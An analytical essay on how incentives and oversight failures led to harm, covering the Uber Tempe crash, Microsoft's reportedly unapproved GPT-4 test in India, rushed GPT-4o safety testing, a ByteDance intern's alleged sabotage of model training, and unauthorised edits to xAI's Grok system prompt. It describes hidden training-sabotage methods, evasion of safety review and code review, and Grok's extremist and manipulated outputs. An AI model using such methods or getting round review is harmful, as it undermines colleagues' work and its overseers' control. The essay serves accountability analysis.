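At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

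The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. Its investigators reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez.

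| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", losing the record of her movement at each switch | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Registered an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
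| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer left |

The car never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

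Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her record unusual events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. According to her phone records, a television show was streaming from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the place where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

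The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Herzberg also contributed by crossing in front of an approaching car at night, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement.

### What Uber's managers had decided

Managers and engineers at Uber had removed several safeguards that could have saved Herzberg when the operator failed. The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

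Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. When avoiding a crash required hard braking, the system waited a second in case the danger was a false alarm or the operator took over. If the crash had become unavoidable by then, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one ready to take over and one in the passenger seat to record how the system behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

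By a rough calculation, an operator who looks away 34 per cent of the time will miss the start of about one emergency in three. Adding a second person who is equally distracted, but at unrelated moments, reduces the time when both are looking away to about 12 per cent (0.34 × 0.34). The benefit is probably larger than this, because few people would watch a television show with a colleague sitting beside them.

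Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations took on safety as an added duty, though he had no experience managing it. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that Uber's list of company "norms" guided safety instead. The list began with "We do the right thing. Period." and included a "bias for action" and "We make bold bets".

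Switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removing the second operator were high-risk actions, but they were not unauthorised by the definitions used here. The people who made those decisions had the power to make them and broke no rule by doing so. Arizona's rules for such tests were also minimal. The clearest unauthorised action was the operator's use of her phone, so an explanation based on incentives has to cover both why she used it and why the car was unsafe when she did.

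### Robbie Miller's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving division and other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published it that December after checking its claims with current and former employees, according to Fortune (2018). Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that the division needed to work on "a culture rooted in safety".

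SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every ...". He complained that operators often did not pay attention and that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also said Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove along the sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he recommended putting a second person back in every car.

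The email is strong evidence of what executives had been told, because Miller wrote it before anyone needed to explain a death. His figures are harder to assess. If cars were damaged every other day, as he wrote, there would have been about fourteen incidents in February alone. Uber's records showed only 37 crashes and other incidents in the eighteen months before the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit Uber's car. The NTSB's figure leaves out small scrapes and cars under manual control, which Miller may have counted.

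Uber could hardly have retrained its operators in five days, but it could have stopped testing, as it did everywhere the day after the crash. When the email became public, Uber told The Information that its team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road", according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*.

### Did a target lead to the crash?

Days after the crash, the New York Times reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. It also reported that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, planned to visit Arizona in April and that local managers wanted to give him a trouble-free ride.

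The number of miles between interventions rises when the car drives better, but it also rises when operators hesitate to take over or engineers make the system slower to react, so a target for it can be met without better driving. The NTSB mentions a similar criticism of California's rule that developers must report how often their systems disengage, which is that a developer could improve its figures by letting the system carry on when it should hand over control. It would also be easier to give a chief executive a smooth ride in a car that seldom brakes hard.

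That makes it plausible that pressure to show progress affected how Uber's cars braked, but Uber gave false alarms as its reason. False alarms are a real problem in an unfinished system, because a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a crash behind it. None of the NTSB's nineteen findings mentions a mileage target or a demonstration.

The link to the operator is weaker still. The engineer in the invented case, who is paid for each change, can ship more by skipping a review. Vasquez gained nothing similar by watching television, since the car covered the same distance whether or not she was looking at the road. If a target for miles between interventions had influenced her, one would expect her to have watched the road but been reluctant to take over, whereas she was not watching. The bonus scheme for operators had three criteria, none of which mentioned miles: professionalism, collaboration,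 and "initiative/ownership".

The best-documented connection between Uber's incentives and Vasquez's conduct is indirect. Uber said that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars, so its wish to test more contributed to Vasquez being alone in the car. This helps explain why nobody stopped her from watching the show, but not why she started watching it.

### Two kinds of cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. The NTSB attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

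Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this order. He thinks the NTSB was right to emphasise that anyone's vigilance would fade after about seventy uneventful trips along the same route, and he finds it inexplicable that the NTSB then named the operator as the main cause. The research the NTSB cites partly supports him. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in a machine, and they do worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Investigators call this automation complacency, a term Green dislikes because it places the fault in the person's mind.

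Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving, about 820 miles in total. If Miller was right that the cars hit something once every 15,000 miles, an operator would have about a 95 per cent chance of completing 820 miles without a collision. She would have learned very little about the danger from her experience, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins.

But fading attention does not explain everything Vasquez did. The show began at 9:16 p.m., and the car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash, so the show was already streaming when she left Uber's garage. People are bad at staying alert through an hour of empty road, but she had arranged her distraction before she started driving. The NTSB described her long downward gaze as deliberate, although it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

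The crash supports both accounts because two separate protections failed, and either could have saved Herzberg. An attentive operator would probably have stopped the car. In most of Volvo's simulations, the car's original braking system would also have stopped it, even with Vasquez looking at her phone. Vasquez chose not to watch the road, but so much depended on her watching because of a series of decisions by managers.

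### Who answered for it in court

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The prosecutors' decision is compatible with the NTSB's conclusions. They had to decide whether they could prove a crime, which is a much narrower question than whether Uber had helped to cause the death. They also made their decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

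People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it.

Much of this idea fits the Tempe crash. Uber's engineers designed a system that relied on the operator to deal with an emergency but did not warn her when it first recognised one, and she was the only person convicted. But Vasquez had more control than the idea implies, because she could have put her phone away and would then have had time to act. The blame she absorbed was also mainly legal, since the NTSB addressed most of its recommendations to regulators, one to Uber and none to operators.

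### The five questions

Vasquez almost certainly knew the rule. Uber's policy stated that "no driver shall use a hand-held mobile device while driving a test vehicle". Trainers went over it with her in June 2017, she signed an agreement to follow the driver policies, and posters next to the drivers' lounge repeated the ban. The NTSB criticised Uber for never having her sign the phone policy separately, but she is very unlikely to have learned anything new by signing it.

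No evidence suggests that anyone ordered or approved what she did. It is less clear whether her managers tolerated it. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Her managers probably did not know what she was doing, but they had made little effort to find out. They also neglected Uber's policy of requiring a drug test after a crash. Her supervisor reached the scene soon after this one, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked her to take a test.

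Uber paid Vasquez a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, during which she began working alone. It is not known whether she was already streaming shows on her phone by then. If she was, the people who judged her professionalism had not checked the recordings that would have shown it.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its policy by using their phones. Its disciplinary rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, which suggests that most may have obeyed the policy, but it made so few checks that the true number of violators could be several times higher. Three former operators described arduous working conditions to a journalist whose article appears in the AI Incident Database, and boredom or fatigue could have tempted many operators to use their phones.

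The best evidence for the incentive account is that the conduct recurred after a fix. By February 2018 Uber had dismissed or retrained everyone it had caught, but in March a different operator was streaming a show at the wheel. Dismissing or retraining individuals had not ended the problem while supervision stayed weak. This supports the incentive account's claims about what an organisation tolerates, but not its claims about targets.

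The period after the crash is less informative because Uber changed so much at once. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also confined the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Uber told FreightWaves (*Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*) that it regretted the death and had made critical improvements to the programme. Two years after testing resumed, it agreed to sell the division to a competitor, Aurora.

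## Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India and OpenAI's GPT-4o launch

In the Tempe crash, an operator broke her employer's rule, while her managers took risks that were within their authority. Two releases of OpenAI's models show the difference more clearly. In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, on users of its Bing search engine in India without a required approval. In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date that left staff about a week for an important set of safety tests on a later model, GPT-4o.

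The evidence on these releases comes from former staff, journalists, the two companies and testimony in a lawsuit. There is no report comparable to the NTSB's on either one.

### What the Deployment Safety Board had to approve

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before the public could use them. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that they had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review. The board had to review such a model before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Bing. Part of the board's job was to discover what the model could do.

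Microsoft says these processes began in 2021 and that GPT-4 went through them. However, it published this description about a year after the India test, and the wording does not make clear whether a trial on a limited number of users counts as a release. Still, putting an OpenAI model into Bing looks like a downstream deployment in the ordinary sense of the words. Letting people use a model before finding out what it can do would also make little sense.

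### The reports from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, according to Fortune (2023). The name became famous the following February, when the new Bing generated messages telling the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was Sydney and that it loved him.

The claim about the missing approval came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. It became public only that June, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft began the test without the safety board's approval. He added that the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

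Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but he was still passing on what others had told him.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied the claim, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it. Microsoft reportedly confirmed the test later, though the NZ Herald's copy of the article carries only the denial.

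The denial had some basis. According to Semafor, Microsoft had said in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. A November 2022 complaint about Sydney therefore doesn't show which model wrote the replies.

But later accounts from inside OpenAI support Kokotajlo. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in a book about the company that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Windows Central, reporting on an extract, says an employee told one of OpenAI's independent directors about the test after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended that meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the same extract, says he had not told the directors about it.

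In 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, gave the same account of the test when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

Together, these accounts make it likely that the test took place without the board's approval, although most of the people who gave them had an interest in the dispute. The directors needed to justify dismissing Altman, and Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. But the directors' complaint was that Altman had kept the test from them, and they gained little by blaming Microsoft for it. Campbell said that the model had not posed a huge risk, which did not help Musk's case.

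### Nobody named

None of these accounts names the person at Microsoft who decided to run the test. Kokotajlo, Hagey and Campbell attribute it to the company. Altman is the only individual they criticise by name over the test, and they criticise him for what he told OpenAI's directors. There is no public evidence that he ordered the test or knew of it before it began.

Somebody must have decided to connect the model to Bing, so a particular person or group may well be responsible. The name could be missing simply because there was no public investigation. Its absence doesn't support the incentive explanation, which would need evidence about how Microsoft set targets for the Bing team or treated people who delayed a release.

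The decision may also have looked proper inside Microsoft. A Bing engineer whose managers had approved the test would have had little reason to think they were breaking a rule. But if the joint process required the safety board's consent, Microsoft's managers could not authorise the test on their own.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders did have the power to set the date for GPT-4o, which they launched in May 2024. The company had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing whether new models could contribute to catastrophes, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use it. In July 2024, a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal reported that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

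OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's anonymous sources said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

A party invitation is weak evidence by itself, since companies plan events around dates they expect to meet, and the testers also expected the model to pass. It matters more whether OpenAI would have postponed the launch after a bad result, but nobody outside the company can know that because the launch went ahead. Still, announcing a party makes a delay more embarrassing, and a tester who finds something worrying on the sixth day has very little time to work out whether it is real.

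Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team. A representative of the preparedness team said the company had met its obligations but conceded that the schedule was tight. The concession about the schedule is more persuasive than the assurance about obligations because it did not serve the company's interests.

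The single week was also only part of the testing, although this hurried part was the one meant to detect the most serious dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, working in 45 languages from early March to late June. They had about ten weeks before the launch, and some of their work continued for about six weeks after it.

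### Approved haste

The launch date served as a metric for GPT-4o. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it was easy to check whether staff met the date but hard to check whether they tested thoroughly. Their model is about incentive pay, however, and the Post's sources described pressure from leaders rather than bonuses.

The role of a launch date in the India test is more of an inference. OpenAI had shown Microsoft its new model in the summer of 2022, and users had the new Bing by the following February, which left little time to develop it. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished model. No published document shows that anyone skipped the safety board to meet a date, but a team in a hurry would have had a reason not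 to wait for the board.

Pressure of this kind can lead to both authorised and unauthorised actions, so it doesn't distinguish one from the other. If the reports are right, the India test was unauthorised because it needed the safety board's approval, which it had not received. The GPT-4o launch was authorised because the people who set the date were entitled to set it.

The GPT-4o launch would look more like an unauthorised action if OpenAI had skipped a test that its own framework required. "We basically failed at the process" could mean that, or it could mean that staff ran every test but did so badly. Nothing in the Post's reporting suggests that the framework set a minimum length for the evaluations, and OpenAI maintained that it had complied, so on this evidence the launch was rushed but approved.

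A rushed launch that leaders have approved can be more dangerous than an unauthorised test. GPT-4o went to far more people than a limited test in India would have reached, and the leaders who approved its schedule could have moved the date. Because they authorised the launch, they are responsible for that decision, whatever commercial pressure they were under.

It can also make later breaches more likely. Staff who see their leaders schedule a safety test around a launch party may conclude that the tests are a formality. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. If he was right, a manager at Microsoft could have expected the board to approve the India test and seen little point in asking.

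### Was the India test too small to matter?

Internet companies routinely test new features on a small share of their users, often in one country, before releasing them everywhere. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this approach in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The Center wanted companies to keep such products in the lab until they were safe.

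Mehdi had a point, because users find faults that testers miss, and it is better for a fault to reach a thousand people than a hundred million. Campbell's view that the model was not very dangerous also supports the objection, as does OpenAI's public release of GPT-4 a few months later without a catastrophe.

A small test is only reassuring if somebody has roughly estimated the danger. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would get something seriously harmful out of the model. The chance that at least one user does so is about 10 per cent if 1,000 people try it, and about 63 per cent if 10,000 do. If the rate were one in ten million, the chance would be negligible in both tests. Microsoft could limit the number of users, but it needed a review to estimate how likely each one was to do harm, and making that estimate was the safety board's job.

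Campbell said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people would follow safety procedures reliably when a more dangerous model came along. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a related point at the same trial, according to Piedmont Exedra. Asked about an alleged release of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review, he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering on the assumption that its allegations were true. But his reasoning is sound, because someone who skips a review doesn't yet know whether the model is safe.

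The objection is stronger against the claim that the test was high-risk. An early version of GPT-4 could plausibly have given some users harmful advice or upset vulnerable people, and a review might have found more serious risks. But none of the published accounts describes serious harm in India, and even a critic of the test thought the danger was modest. The test belongs near the bottom of the high-risk category, and someone who accepts Campbell's estimate could reasonably exclude it.

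### The five questions

Microsoft as a company knew of the approval process because it had helped create it. It is uncertain whether the people who ran the India test knew that the process applied to them. They might have thought that a limited trial was exempt, or that their managers had handled the approval. Outsiders cannot rule out an honest misunderstanding without seeing the late-2022 rules.

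Somebody senior at Microsoft probably approved the test, because one engineer could hardly have put another company's unreleased model into Bing unnoticed, but no public record confirms this. There is more evidence that the safety board tolerated the test. If Kokotajlo's account is correct, the board found out and let the wider release go ahead. The board's predecessor approved GPT-4 in early 2023, as Shaw mentioned, but that approval covered the later release and could not authorise a test that had already happened.

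Nothing published shows that anyone earned a bonus, a promotion or even praise for the test. Nor is there any report of a punishment.

Testing products on the public, as many companies did, is different from skipping a required approval. The closest parallel from the same period involves three enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved all three, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The summary contains no claim that OpenAI released the other two without approval, so this is evidence of confusion or dishonesty about the safety board's decisions rather than of a second breach.

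Nobody has described a fix, so it is impossible to say whether the conduct recurred after one, but something similar was alleged within about a year. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman's statement was false. If they were right, a different company bypassed the same board, which suggests that the board was weak. But the allegation is also about what one named man told a colleague, so it supports an explanation based on individual conduct more strongly than anything known about the test in India does.

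## Two cases blamed on one person: ByteDance's intern and xAI's prompt edits

ByteDance and xAI each blamed one member of staff when something went wrong, whereas nobody has publicly named whoever decided to run Microsoft's test in India. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging colleagues' training of AI models and then sued him. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed an unnamed employee in 2025 for changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

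### ByteDance's statement and lawsuit

In October 2024, a message spread through groups on WeChat, China's leading social media platform, claiming that an intern had planted destructive code in a big technology company's model training. It put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and tens of millions of dollars (Wu, 2024). Other posts alleged that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless" (Fortune, 2024).

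ByteDance confirmed part of the story, saying that an intern in its commercialisation technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. It called the reported figures for GPUs and losses exaggerated. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the company also denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

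In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance said the sabotage took place in June and July 2024 and that the intern did it because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company reported him to two industry associations and his university (Chen, 2024, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). It also sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (The Star, 2024) reports that companies in China rarely sue an intern or ask for so much.

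The intern was Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University who had worked at ByteDance since 2021. About ten days after the court took the case, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a best-paper award to a study of image generation with Tian as its first author. He had done the work with the ByteDance team he was accused of sabotaging.

The court found that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relayed a Bloomberg interview with him in October 2026. The 500,000 yuan is about 6 per cent of what ByteDance had asked for. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

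### Two accounts of what the intern did

Tian gave his account on a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said that in 2024 a new intern took computing resources from other people and then began stopping their programs, targeting the quieter people. The others complained to the team's leader, he said, but nothing happened, so he had a GPT model write a program to freeze or stop the new intern's jobs. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business news site, reports that he admitted breaking the rules but denied touching anyone else's experiments.

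Former colleagues published a rebuttal the same day. Five of them gave their names, including the first author of the image-generation project LlamaGen and two lead authors of the video-generation project Goku.

| | Tian's account | His former colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About ten days | Mid-March to 30 July 2024 |
| Frequency | About five times | Repeatedly, for more than four months |
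| Work affected | One intern's jobs | The LlamaGen and Goku projects |
| Method | A program that stopped or froze jobs | Hidden changes to training code, model files and the handling of data |

The colleagues list files they say they found in Tian's directory. Training normally changes a model step by step so that its errors shrink. One file allegedly reversed the direction, so the errors grew. Another doubled the size of each step while the logs kept showing normal values. A third used the current time to decide the order of the training data, so engineers could never repeat a run exactly to find out what had gone wrong.

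Another alleged change made one machine very occasionally skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job. Rare faults like this are very hard to find. If the chance of a skip were 1 in 10,000 at each step, a test of 1,000 steps would run cleanly about 90 per cent of the time, but a full run of 50,000 steps would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing.

If the colleagues are right, Tian did something far more elaborate than he admits. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), though very critical of him, cautions that the technical details come from one side of the dispute and that he had not publicly responded to them. The witnesses have a grievance because their own work suffered, but they have also put their reputations behind the accusation, which anonymous accusers had not done. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the online profiles of three witnesses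 and found that they had all been interns at ByteDance, which helps to confirm who they are but does not show where the files came from.

Tian's account has changed. According to a ByteDance insider quoted in UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, he said in 2024 that a different intern had carried out the attack, and he complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. The insider said ByteDance sued him because of these denials. Tian has since admitted interfering, against his own interest, so there is little doubt that he deliberately disrupted at least one colleague's work. ByteDance's notice doesn't settle how much he did, because the period it gives is much longer than the ten days in his account and much shorter than the four and a half months in his colleagues' account.

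### Did he want the computing power for himself?

Nearly every account of Tian's motive involves computing power. ByteDance's notice mentions only dissatisfaction with resource allocation. The Chinese outlet Jiemian had reported much the same in October 2024, according to Wu. Neither claims that he was trying to get more GPUs for his own project.

That more specific claim is poorly sourced. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned web page by people who wanted the award withdrawn, alleges that he meant to "monopolize all available resources". am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* reports that he told Bloomberg something similar, but am730 got the interview third-hand. ITHome and UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* relay the same interview and report nearly the opposite, that he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. On the podcast,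 he denied competing for computing power.

The alleged methods don't fit either motive very well. Stopping a job frees its GPUs for other people, but a frozen job still occupies them, and a job that trains in the wrong direction uses them fully. Huxiu makes this point against Tian's claim that he was helping his colleagues, and adds that LlamaGen used fewer than a hundred GPUs, so there was no monopoly to protest against when the trouble began. These methods wouldn't have freed GPUs for Tian either, which counts against a simple grab for GPUs.

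He could have gained indirectly if managers had given up on a failing project and moved its GPUs elsewhere. He may also have seen LlamaGen as a rival, because it and his own paper both aimed to outperform the standard image-generation method. The unsigned page alleges that he wanted to eliminate competing research, but its only evidence for that motive is the sabotage itself. It is therefore fair to say that a dispute over computing power lay behind the case, but too early to conclude that he was trying to get more of that power for his own work.

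### How far one person explains the sabotage

Even so, ByteDance is probably the strongest case at any AI company for blaming the individual. Tian acted deliberately, had a personal grievance and at first denied everything. Researchers at AI companies compete for GPUs all the time, and very few attack each other's training runs. The sabotage also did not help ByteDance get its work done, so it was not what Luhmann calls useful illegality.

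ByteDance's mistake, on the available evidence, was making sabotage easy. An intern could apparently alter files that other teams' work depended on, and Jiemian reported that a specialist machine-learning team could not find the cause of the trouble. If the colleagues' dates are right, ByteDance took more than four months to catch him. Better access controls would have limited the damage whatever his motive was.

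Tian's claim that his leader ignored complaints may matter more. If managers let one intern stop other people's jobs, they taught the team that taking computing power from colleagues carried no penalty. Tian then chose a worse version of the same behaviour. However, he is the only source for the claim, and he has an obvious reason to spread the blame.

### The first change to Grok, February 2025

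In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling the chatbot to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. He added that the person came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

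The employee's time at OpenAI doesn't seem to explain the edit. Musk had been feuding with OpenAI's leaders for years, so few people would expect its former staff to join xAI in the habit of protecting him. Babuschkin may have meant that a newcomer didn't know to ask first. If so, xAI had not made its rule clear, or perhaps had no rule, and the edit may not have been unauthorised.

Babuschkin, a founder of xAI, also said publicly that "the system is working as it should", because the company let users read the prompts. But users found the new line only after it had gone live. One employee had been able to change how Grok answered everybody without a second person reviewing the change.

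### The second change, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X, Musk's social network. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, such as ones about a streaming service's new name or a baseball player's salary, by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got the same kind of answer when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. She told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear much more often than intended (Newsday, 2025).

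xAI issued a statement late the next day. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy, and that whoever made it had circumvented the code review process. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company promised three fixes:

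- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to deal, around the clock, with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

Of these measures, only compulsory review would stop an edit like the one in May from going live. Published prompts and round-the-clock monitoring help people find a bad edit sooner, and users could already see the prompts in February. By promising compulsory review, xAI also in effect admitted that its existing process had not been enough to prevent one person from changing a product used by millions.

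### The July failure

xAI changed the prompt again on 7 July 2025. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. The next day Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X.

xAI apologised on 12 July. It blamed an update to code that fed into the Grok account, which for 16 hours had put outdated instructions back into use and led Grok to echo extremist posts. It did not blame a rogue employee or call the update unauthorised, so as far as anyone outside knows, the staff who made it were doing their jobs. This makes xAI's statement in May slightly more believable, since the company evidently did not accuse an individual every time Grok misbehaved.

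The fixes seem to have been of limited help here. People outside xAI could now read the published prompts, but the company said the fault lay in other code. Whatever review the update went through did not catch it.

The outdated instructions included one to keep replies engaging, and xAI acknowledged that the instructions had led Grok to set aside its values to engage users. Of the three incidents, this one comes closest to involving a metric, because companies commonly measure how much people use a product. But an instruction to a chatbot doesn't show that xAI judged its staff by engagement. Neither the company's statements nor the press reports on the February and May edits mention such a target, so there is no good reason to think one caused those edits.

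### Three explanations for the edits

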